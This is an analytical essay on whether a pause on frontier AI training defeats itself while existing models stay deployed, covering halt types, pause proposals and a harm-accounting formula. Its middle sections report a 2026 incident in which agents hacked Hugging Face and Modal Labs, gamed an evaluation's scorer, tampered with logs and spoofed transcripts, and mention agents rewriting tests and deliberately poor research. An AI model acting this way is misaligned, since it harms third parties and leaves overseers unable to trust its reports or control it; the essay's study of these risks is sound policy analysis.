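# Does a pause on AI training fail if existing models stay deployed?

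## What a training-only pause stops and what it leaves running

A pause on AI training is a temporary halt to making AI models more capable than existing ones. It can come from a law, an agreement between companies or one company's decision. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and most do not restrict existing models. A company that pauses training therefore still serves its existing models to customers, some of whom use them to write scam emails. Some people conclude that such a pause defeats itself. Others reply that its purpose is to prevent the next model, and that the scam emails would have been sent without a pause too. The dispute has had practical consequences since 2026, when developers halted some of their own training.

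To judge a training-only pause, we need to know exactly what it stops. A frontier model goes through several stages between its first training run and when its developer retires it, and the effects of a halt depend on which stage it stops.

### From the training run to the public

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and warns that they often overlap. The most expensive is pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until they capture a broad range of patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". A halt at this stage prevents new base models but does not affect models that have already finished pretraining.

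Post-training then refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, for instance by automatically checking whether a piece of code is correct. Post-training was mostly finishing work a few years ago, but Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A halt to pretraining alone would therefore let a developer make an existing base model much better at mathematics or programming. A serious training pause has to cover post-training too, at least where it makes a frontier model more capable. But developers also use post-training to make models safer, so a flat ban would block those safety improvements as well.

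Next the developer builds a usable system around the model, which need not involve any training. Engineers add filters against harmful requests, access to the web and other tools, and "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. They can also let the model work longer on a problem before it answers. Tools, scaffolding and extra time can all raise what an existing model achieves without changing its weights, and a halt to training doesn't prevent developers from adding them.

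Companies usually deploy a finished system internally first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, partly because AI companies most want to automate their own researchers' work. As an early sign, they cite Google, which by 2024 was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before their public release, and a company may keep other models in-house permanently.

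A training-only pause would let the company's own engineers keep using its existing models, which a halt to internal use would prevent. A model that finished training a week before the pause could still write code and analyse experiments to help prepare for its successor, the more capable model that the company would have trained and released without the pause. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had halted internal use. When a public product misbehaves, people notice and press the company to fix it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes governments and the public as lacking basic visibility into internal deployment.

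General release makes the model available to outside users. The company can keep the weights private and offer access through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can later shut off access. Nobody can recall published weights, and Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards on models released this way are easier to remove.

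### Four kinds of halt

People use the word "pause" for a halt at almost any of these points, which has caused much avoidable disagreement. In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten overview of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. Four terms will distinguish the possibilities.

A *training-only pause* stops developers from training more capable frontier models but lets existing models stay in use. In a *release hold*, a developer withholds a new model from outside users but may keep training it and using it internally. *Withdrawal* takes a public model out of service. A *full research halt* stops training as well as the experiments and algorithmic work that lead to better models.

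| Kind of halt | New capability | Internal use | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only pause | No new frontier training; better tools and longer run times can still add something | Continues | Continues |
| Release hold | Training can continue | Continues, and can include the new model | Older models continue; the new one stays unavailable |
| Withdrawal of a deployed model | Training can continue | Can continue unless the developer ends it too | Ends on the developer's servers; downloaded copies keep running |
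| Full research halt | Stops, apart from what outside users build around existing models | Stops for AI research; other uses can continue | Continues unless someone also orders a withdrawal |

During a release hold, a company may keep training at full speed with the new model's help. People can easily mistake the hold for the stricter measure because they see a product delayed, while customers may not notice a training-only pause for months because they keep using the same chatbot. A government or company can also combine the measures, for example by halting frontier training and withdrawing one particular model.

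Training below the frontier can also continue if a training-only pause covers only frontier models. One common method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher. But it can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret.

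### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal for a training-only pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

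The letter states that its proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months developing shared safety protocols, and research was to shift towards making existing systems safer and more reliable. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause did not extend to the use of systems already on the market. It also responded to the charge that the institute did not care about present harms by listing several, including misinformation and weaponisation, and pointing to other measures the institute supported against them, such as the European Union's AI Act. The drafters of the best-known pause proposal therefore knew that it left GPT-4 available to its users, including malicious ones, and chose that scope anyway.

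Nobody can measure the power of a system that does not exist yet, so the institute suggested using a threshold on the total computation in a training run instead. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asks whether a moratorium would cover only training or also related technologies, some of which might make powerful AI possible with smaller systems or less training. A threshold set to catch very large training runs could miss part of what developers now gain from post-training, and it would miss everything they gain by giving a finished model more computation when it answers.

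The laboratories did not pause, as MIT Technology Review (2023) noted six months later. A pause might not have changed much. Alexander reports a common view that the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Short training-only pauses generally have this weakness, because they stop only training that would otherwise have happened during the pause.

More demanding proposals also exempted existing models. In *What’s in a Pause?*, also from 2023, David Manheim dismissed a voluntary six-month pause as a distraction and argued for an international moratorium run by a standing body. He took it as widely agreed that current systems would not be withdrawn and that academics could keep studying them. He wanted misuse handled by other means, with governments immediately monitoring how people use large models and enforcing existing laws.

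### Scope as a choice

Leaving deployed models in service is common in pause proposals, but nothing in the idea of a pause requires it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), designed a scheme with a much wider scope. It begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities or help develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses, other developers receive notice and pause related work too, and they all resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The paper contains what amounts to a menu of activities to halt:

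- *Development.* The developer stops training the model that failed, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and stops developing similar models.
- *Deployment.* The developer does not deploy that model or similar ones.
- *Access.* The developer restricts access to similar models that it has already deployed.
- *Related research.* The developer stops publishing research that could help others build a model with the same capabilities. Alaga and Schuett think that it should arguably stop doing such research as well, but say they are less certain of this.

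The 2023 letter called for only the first of the four items, while GovAI's scheme includes all four. The third requires restricting access to a model, which is impossible once its weights are public, so under the scheme participating developers would not publish frontier weights in the first place. The scheme doesn't specify how similar another model must be to the failed one to be paused as well. It also halts fine-tuning of the failed model, yet lists fine-tuning among the methods for making that model safer during the pause. Presumably, whether fine-tuning is allowed depends on its purpose, which is difficult for an outside inspector to verify.

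GovAI's proposal says it "would be inconsistent" to make developers pause development while still allowing them to deploy the model. This objection fits GovAI's own scheme, which starts when a test finds danger in a particular model. It would be strange to halt work on that model and go on selling it. The letter's signatories, however, were mainly worried about systems that nobody had built. If the danger lies in the next model, it is consistent to halt work on that model while keeping the present one in service.

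### Early and late, misuse and misalignment

That reconciliation depends on when the pause begins. An *early pause* begins while the strongest models are still well short of serious danger. The pause proposed in 2023 would have been early, since even Manheim, who wanted strong restrictions, wrote that the AI of that year posed no immediate existential risk, though he thought it was already doing significant damage. A *late pause* begins when the strongest models are already dangerous or close to it. Alexander describes a version called the "surgical pause", in which developers wait to halt until just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers would have more advanced models to study.

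The dangers of AI include misuse and misalignment. *Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI model, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write messages that appear to come from a victim's bank. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an engineer might ask an AI agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more prone to finding loopholes in their evaluations, though this is far less serious than a catastrophe.

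The exemption for deployed models is harder to defend in a late pause, because the models that stay in service are the strongest ever released, perhaps strong enough to help with serious crimes. GovAI's charge of inconsistency then seems to apply after all. A commenter on Manheim's essay wrote that existing systems may well be harmful, but that a pause in frontier AI would do nothing to reduce those harms, so it is confusing to offer them as a reason for one. That remark counts against a bad argument for pausing, but it does not show that a pause fails to prevent a successor. It remains to be settled whether misuse of the deployed models would undo the pause or merely continue as before.

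## Which risks a late pause is meant to reduce

A pause that leaves existing models in service can't stop people from misusing those models. But most people who want to slow frontier AI are mainly worried about something else, namely misalignment in a future system that is capable enough to do enormous damage. Their case for a late pause rests on three claims:

- Dangerous misalignment becomes more likely, or more damaging, as models become more capable.
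- New training and AI-assisted research are the main sources of new capability.
- Developers can use the time gained to make later systems safer.

The case for a late pause depends on three assumptions. If capable models are easy to align, a pause prevents little. If capability can grow without new training runs, halting training addresses only part of the problem. If nobody can make good use of the time, the pause only delays the danger.

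### What the advocates fear

The most prominent recent call to slow down is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He gives two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build the next generation of AI systems. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Both reasons concern loss of control, but he also lists economic disruption and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks.

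Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter does not mention misuse by name, but some signatories raised it in their personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly increase the consequences of both misuse and misalignment. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities, an ability that could enable large-scale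 cyberattacks.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, is more pessimistic. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers soon build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities.

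Barnett and Scher also rate several possible futures on each of the four risks. In one, the US government takes over frontier development and races to stay ahead of other countries. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because a government project can centralise safeguards and limit who gets the technology, but they rate the risk of loss of control as high. These ratings are only two people's judgements, but they illustrate that a policy can do a lot about misuse and very little about misalignment. It is therefore at least possible for a training-only pause to do the reverse.

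None of these advocates proposes exactly a late training-only pause, so someone who favours one can use their reasons but can't cite them as supporters. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) pointed out that the signatories of the July letter wanted the ability to brake and did not call for anyone to use it yet. Barnett and Scher want a global halt that covers deployment as well as training, starts before AI reaches dangerous levels and possibly lasts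 for decades.

### Misalignment in more capable models

Much of the recent evidence comes from the July incident. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model with reduced refusals on ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in network software, gained further access rights and reached a machine connected to the internet. They identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of solutions to the test and broke into its systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs.

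Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a six-day investigation that OpenAI let them conduct at its premises on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days coordinating to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents were supposed to work alone, but according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack. Their apparent motive was to find out how the scoring program worked. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed, which suggests that developers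 can't always learn what their agents did by reading the agents' own records.

No human wanted Hugging Face hacked, so the hack was a case of misalignment, not misuse. The claim that misalignment gets worse with capability can mean that more capable models do more damage when they are misaligned, or that they are more likely to be misaligned.

Amodei relies on the version about damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dates and the dollar figure are one well-informed person's forecast, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. If agents behave just as badly and become more able, they will do more harm unless defences improve at the same rate.

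The claim that losing control is likely needs further support. Barnett and Scher argue that researchers understand very little about what goals a system develops in training and cannot properly inspect its motivations. Meanwhile, competition pushes companies to deploy systems that pursue long-term goals with little human oversight. They acknowledge that they do not argue thoroughly that losing control is likely, and they refer readers to other work for that argument.

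The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against this second version in the 2023 debate on pausing. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well because they can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. She also pointed to the standard training method, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of the network's weights in whatever direction improves its performance. A secret plan to harm people doesn't improve performance, she argued, so training would tend to remove it.

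The July incident exposes a gap in that argument. Gradient descent may well remove bad behaviour that doesn't help a model get a high score, but cheating does help, so training can strengthen the habit if the environment lets cheats through. It is uncertain whether this happened at OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and noticed the board only after the hack. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). If they did, halting such runs would stop one source of the problem, but if the behaviour came mostly from putting many agents to work with poor isolation, halting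 training would leave it in place.

One incident can't establish a trend, and this one involved a model with reduced refusals on a test that called for hacking. Amodei reports similar though less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. He also argues, in his November essay, that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a fair objection to treating misalignment as a simple function of capability, but a weaker one to slowing down, since careful training and inspection both take time.

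### How capability grows

A training pause is worthwhile only if most new capability comes from training. Pretraining and post-training account for a large part of it, but it is harder to say how much AI-assisted research adds.

AI already speeds up some of the work of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But the eightfold increase in code does not mean an equal increase in progress, because some of the code may be trivial, and researchers also have to choose good ideas and wait for experiments to finish.

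*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that runaway acceleration from self-improving AI is possible but not inevitable, as some people assume it is. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that AI does nearly all AI research, so that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the rate of research. If each doubling of the total research done so far yields more than one further doubling of efficiency, progress keeps speeding up. If it yields less than one, because good ideas are getting harder to find, the growth rate falls over time. Nobody knows with confidence which case applies to AI research.

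The more AI-assisted research adds to AI progress, the more urgent the danger is and the less of that progress a halt to training alone stops. If such research adds little, a halt to training stops most of the remaining growth, but the danger is also less urgent. People who expect rapid self-improvement therefore have the most reason to want a late pause and the most reason to want it to cover more than training.

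### What developers could do with the time

Belrose's main objection was that a pause would break the feedback loop that alignment research depends on. In her view, people get complex systems right by trying them, seeing what fails and correcting it. During a pause, researchers would have to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people worried about alignment had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and produced mostly theory, much of which she regards as useless or misleading. She also thought that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, so halting one would hold up the other.

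Amodei now accepts much of this, at least for 2023. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment.

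Belrose's argument was aimed at an early pause and is much weaker against a late one. The investigation of the July incident, for example, looked at how a thousand agents divide up the work of deceiving a scoring program, which nobody could have learned from GPT-4. Researchers can now study such behaviour in existing models, and a training-only pause would let them continue because it leaves those models running.

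Part of the objection still holds, however. Researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it produces a safer model. They can retrain existing models or train smaller ones, if the pause allows it, but they can't check whether the method still works on a successor that does not exist. The July incident involved a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If some failures only appear in stronger models, researchers will eventually run out of new things to learn during each pause, and we have no good estimate of when.

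Belrose's second worry was about the end of a pause. Chips would keep improving while training was paused, and once the pause ended, developers could use all that improvement at once. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden jumps of this kind. She assumed the amount of computation a dollar buys would continue to double every two and a half years, which multiplies it by 16 over ten years and by 256 over twenty.

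By her figures, this is a serious problem for a pause that lasts decades. After the year or two that Amodei has in mind, the same rate would mean a dollar buys only about 1.3 to 1.7 times as much computation. The true jump would probably be larger, because companies could also stockpile chips and save up ideas for better training, but the problem would still be much smaller than in her example.

A short pause may not give researchers enough time to learn how to shape the goals of advanced AI reliably. Barnett and Scher think this may take decades of dedicated effort, and their halt would continue until researchers had robust solutions. The mathematician Olle Häggström also thinks that slowing down is inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from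 90 to 50 kilometres per hour doesn't remove the danger and the driver needs to stop. A year of research would help a great deal if alignment is a hard engineering problem that current models can help to solve, and much less if Barnett and Scher are right. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle how hard alignment is, but it does show that researchers now have something relevant to work on.

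The time also has uses beyond alignment research. Those Amodei gave include better operational discipline at the companies, interpretability (the science of understanding what happens inside AI models) and more testing, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted society to have time to "harden" around new capability levels, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, mentions better security around biology laboratories. Much of this would also help against misuse, since fixing a flaw in a company's network keeps out criminals as well as runaway agents.

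All of this assumes that a pause actually delays stronger models. If one company stops and its competitors continue, one of them will build the stronger model anyway. *Pacing the Frontier* stresses that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Even some of its signatories doubted that coordination would go well. The Decoder quotes one, Danny Sawyer of Google, as calling deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

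### How models already in use affect misalignment

Continued deployment carries a risk of misalignment as well as misuse, because existing models can act against instructions, as OpenAI's agents did. A training-only pause that began on 1 July 2026 would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was evaluating models that it already had. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from public use would not have prevented it either, since the attack came from an internal test. To stop it, OpenAI would have had to improve isolation and monitoring or halt the test. A training-only pause therefore leaves some risk of misalignment in place, but it can keep that risk from growing through new and more capable models.

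Internal use is a bigger weakness of a training-only pause. A company's researchers could still use their strongest model to prepare its successor. For example, they could have it run experiments small enough to be exempt and look for methods that get more out of the same computation. Some of the gains would be available immediately, as better tools for existing models or as small models that match larger ones. The rest would have to wait for the next big training run.

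A hypothetical company is ready to train its next model when a six-month halt begins. Its researchers spend the halt using their existing AI system to develop the methods they had planned for the model after that. When the halt ends, the company puts the improvements planned for both models into a single training run. The pause has delayed the next model by six months and made it more capable than it would have been. This is the sudden jump Belrose feared, though here it comes from research rather than cheaper chips. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how much safety work the company did during the halt, and on whether it also used its AI system for that work.

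A misaligned model might also do its research badly on purpose. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* includes a rough list of safeguards for companies that use AI to speed up AI development. Among them are monitoring good enough to prevent a misaligned AI from "poisoning" that development, approval by a responsible outside party before any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, and speed limits on AI development. Amodei has also proposed a speed limit, as Singh noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026), and Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day waiting period before it applies a new frontier model to capability research. According to the Noahpinion post, whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI is the biggest question in the debate on pacing.

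This weakness directly affects the main aim of a late pause and is unrelated to public misuse. If a company closed its chatbot to the public, its own researchers could keep using the model to build a successor. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, came close to suggesting this. He thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Under such a release hold, the capabilities that worry Amodei could keep growing inside the companies.

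Public access does play some part, because AI researchers elsewhere are customers too. Barnett and Scher warn that a widely available model can be dangerous even if it doesn't directly help terrorists, because it may help more groups do frontier AI research and so make a coordinated pause harder. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict both its staff and its customers in using its strongest models for AI research, but this restriction would not affect other uses of the same models, such as writing scam emails.

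## The two claims about misuse and how to count them

The scam emails are the start of a common objection to pausing. Criminals already do serious harm with deployed models, and a training-only pause lets them carry on, so the pause can look like a failure from its first day. Written out in full, this *leakage argument* has four steps:

1. Deployed AI models enable serious misuse.
2. A training-only pause leaves those models deployed.
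3. So the misuse continues during the pause.
4. So the pause has no benefit, or does harm.

Critics rarely make the argument in this form, but parts of it are easy to find. In *Elon Musk wants to pause AI training*, a TechRadar opinion piece about the March 2023 letter, Lance Ulanoff pointed out that nobody would stop using ChatGPT, Bing or Google's Bard during a six-month pause. He worried more about false information than about crime, and concluded that these systems needed more training. An argument closer to misuse appeared after Amodei's essay of September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, AI agents now run entire fraud schemes without a human operator, and most of the people who study, deploy and defend against AI do not think slowing frontier development is the fix.

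The first three steps are sound. Fraud with existing models is real, and the second step is true by definition. Some people who favour slowing down even present the second step as an attraction. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez says we could stop companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow and still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as we do today. People who use these models for fraud could keep using them too.

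The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three, which only describe what happens during a pause. To tell whether a pause helps or harms, we need to compare it with the *no-pause baseline*, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the pause. Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year during a pause with the help of an existing chatbot, and would have stolen the same amount if training had continued. The pause has neither reduced nor increased the gang's thefts.

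The leakage argument therefore runs together two claims:

- *The coverage claim:* misuse of deployed models that would have happened anyway also happens during a training-only pause.
- *The self-defeat claim:* a training-only pause causes so much extra misuse of deployed models that it cancels all the harm the pause prevents.

The coverage claim is true, and supporters of a pause should admit it. The self-defeat claim is about cause and effect, so it needs a different kind of evidence. A long list of frauds committed during a pause would support the coverage claim, but we could learn almost nothing from it about self-defeat without knowing how many of those frauds the pause had caused.

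### Counting both sides

We can make this precise by comparing the total expected harm with and without a pause. The expected harm from each possible event is its size multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 billion.

Over a fixed period, such as a year, the harm without a pause has three parts:

*misalignment harm without the pause + existing misuse + successor misuse*

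Existing misuse is misuse of already deployed models that would occur with or without the pause. Successor misuse is what people would do with the new models that the pause prevents. With the pause, the total is:

*misalignment harm with the pause + existing misuse + extra misuse*

Extra misuse is misuse of already deployed models that occurs only because of the pause. To find the benefit of the pause, we subtract the second total from the first. Existing misuse appears in both, so it cancels, which leaves:

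*Benefit = A + S − E*

Here A is the fall in expected harm from misalignment, S is the successor misuse avoided and E is the extra misuse of existing models. E could be negative if companies and governments used the pause to improve their defences and misuse fell below the baseline. Altman's idea of giving society time to "harden" suggests this possibility.

If S equals E, the pause doesn't change total misuse, and its whole benefit is A. If E is larger than S, the pause makes misuse worse but may still be worthwhile because of its effect on misalignment. It loses its entire benefit only if E − S is at least as large as A. Showing that a pause makes misuse somewhat worse is therefore not enough to show that it defeats itself.

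An invented example shows how far apart these thresholds can be. Suppose over one year existing misuse causes 10 units of harm and successors would add another 5. The pause reduces expected misalignment harm from 40 to 10. The table gives the totals for three amounts of extra misuse.

| Invented units of harm over one year | No pause | Pause, E = 0 | Pause, E = 5 | Pause, E = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
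| Misalignment | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Existing misuse | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Successor misuse | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra misuse | 0 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Total harm | 55 | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| Benefit of the pause | | 35 | 30 | 0 |

With no extra misuse, the benefit is 35, because the pause prevents 30 units of misalignment harm and the 5 units of misuse that successors would have added. A critic might instead subtract the 10 units of misuse that continue during the pause from the 30 units of misalignment harm prevented, and so put the benefit at 20. This counts misuse that would have happened anyway against the pause, and leaves out the 5 units that successors would have added. If existing misuse were 1,000 units instead of 10, the same method would put the benefit at −970, although the pause would still leave the world 35 units better off.

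In this example, the pause makes misuse worse overall only if E exceeds 5, which means misuse of existing models rises by more than half. The pause loses its whole benefit only if E reaches 35, when misuse of existing models has risen from 10 to 45.

Other numbers would give other thresholds, and A matters most. Someone who thinks misalignment is a minor problem might say the pause reduces it by only 2 units. The pause would then lose its whole benefit once E reached 7. I suspect many disagreements about whether misuse defeats a pause are really about how dangerous the next models would be.

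The formula doesn't give values for A, S and E, and any value for A is little better than a guess. Using the formula also means measuring bank fraud and a loss of control over AI in the same units, which is hard to do without arbitrary choices. But it does show which quantities we need to estimate, and the total amount of existing misuse is not one of them, although it is probably the easiest to find evidence about.

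The formula also covers only harm from misuse and misalignment, so it leaves out the benefits that more advanced AI would have brought. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that these benefits can be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligent AI might cure. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it doesn't kill them. Building it at once then increases average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. These figures depend heavily on his assumption about how well AI could prevent ageing, and he considers only people alive today. Still, if such lost benefits outweigh the harm a pause prevents, they are a reason against pausing whether or not people misuse the models that stay in service.

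The benefits of existing models cancel out, just as their misuse does, because both occur with or without a pause. Rodriguez says that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. If so, the world would lose less by pausing, but a supporter can't credit the pause with discoveries that scientists would have made with the same models anyway.

### What leakage means in climate policy

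Climate researchers have a similar problem, and their definition of leakage is useful here. When one country restricts its carbon emissions, they may rise elsewhere. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 million tonnes and causes a rise of 20 million tonnes abroad, the leakage is 20%.

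The IPCC describes two ways this can happen. A climate policy can make fossil fuels more expensive at home, so production moves to places with laxer rules. It can also reduce world demand for fossil fuels, which lowers their price and leads countries without such a policy to burn more of them. In both cases the policy causes emissions that would not otherwise have occurred.

Now suppose that a neighbouring country emits 500 million tonnes a year both before and after the tax. These emissions matter for the climate, but the leakage is zero. They are a *coverage gap*, a source of harm that the policy neither addresses nor changes.

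Other definitions are even more explicit about causation. CEESE's *Carbon leakage* quotes the International Energy Agency, which counts only increases and reductions that occur "as a result of" the policy. A later IPCC definition, reproduced in IPBES's *leakage effect*, measures the reduction against a baseline and counts only increases that the policy induces.

The distinction affects how many carbon credits a project can sell. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries could earn credits by reducing emissions. IPAM's *Leakage or escape* explains that an increase in emissions outside the project counts as leakage if it is measurable and attributable to the project, and that leakage reduces the project's credits. A wind farm would lose credits for emissions it caused elsewhere, but not because an unrelated coal plant kept running. The leakage argument counts the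 continued misuse of existing models against a training pause, which is like taking credits from the wind farm because the coal plant kept running.

We can define a training-only pause's leakage rate in the same way, as E divided by A + S. In the invented example, the rate is zero if there is no extra misuse, about 14% if E is 5, and 100% if E is 35. The existing misuse of 10 doesn't affect the rate. For misuse alone, we can divide E by S, which gives 100% when E is 5 because the extra misuse cancels all the successor misuse avoided. The same pause can thus lose everything it achieves against misuse while keeping most of its total benefit, so anyone who says that a pause "leaks" should specify the denominator.

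A coverage gap still needs attention, and even much stricter proposals have one. Barnett and Scher want a global halt that covers deployment, but they expect that some AI systems would keep running because of their minimal risk. They list how to identify those systems as an open question.

The analogy is limited because harms from AI are much harder to compare than carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount wherever it comes from, so it is reasonable to divide one quantity of emissions by another. Even for carbon, the IPCC warns that this simple ratio misses part of the effects, and it reports that modelling studies produce widely varying results. We have nothing like those models for AI misuse, so a precise leakage rate for a pause would deserve a lot of suspicion.

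A pause might also move training elsewhere, which would be a closer parallel to carbon leakage than continued misuse is. Belrose's 2023 essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would push capabilities research underground and into countries with looser rules. This would be leakage in the full sense, because the pause would cause it. But it would make A and S smaller, because somebody else would build the successors. Withdrawing every existing chatbot would do little to keep research from moving.

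### Where critics miscount

The main error in the leakage argument is counting existing misuse against a pause, but critics make others. One is judging a policy aimed at misalignment only by its effect on misuse. This considers S − E but ignores A, which is the main reason most advocates give for slowing down.

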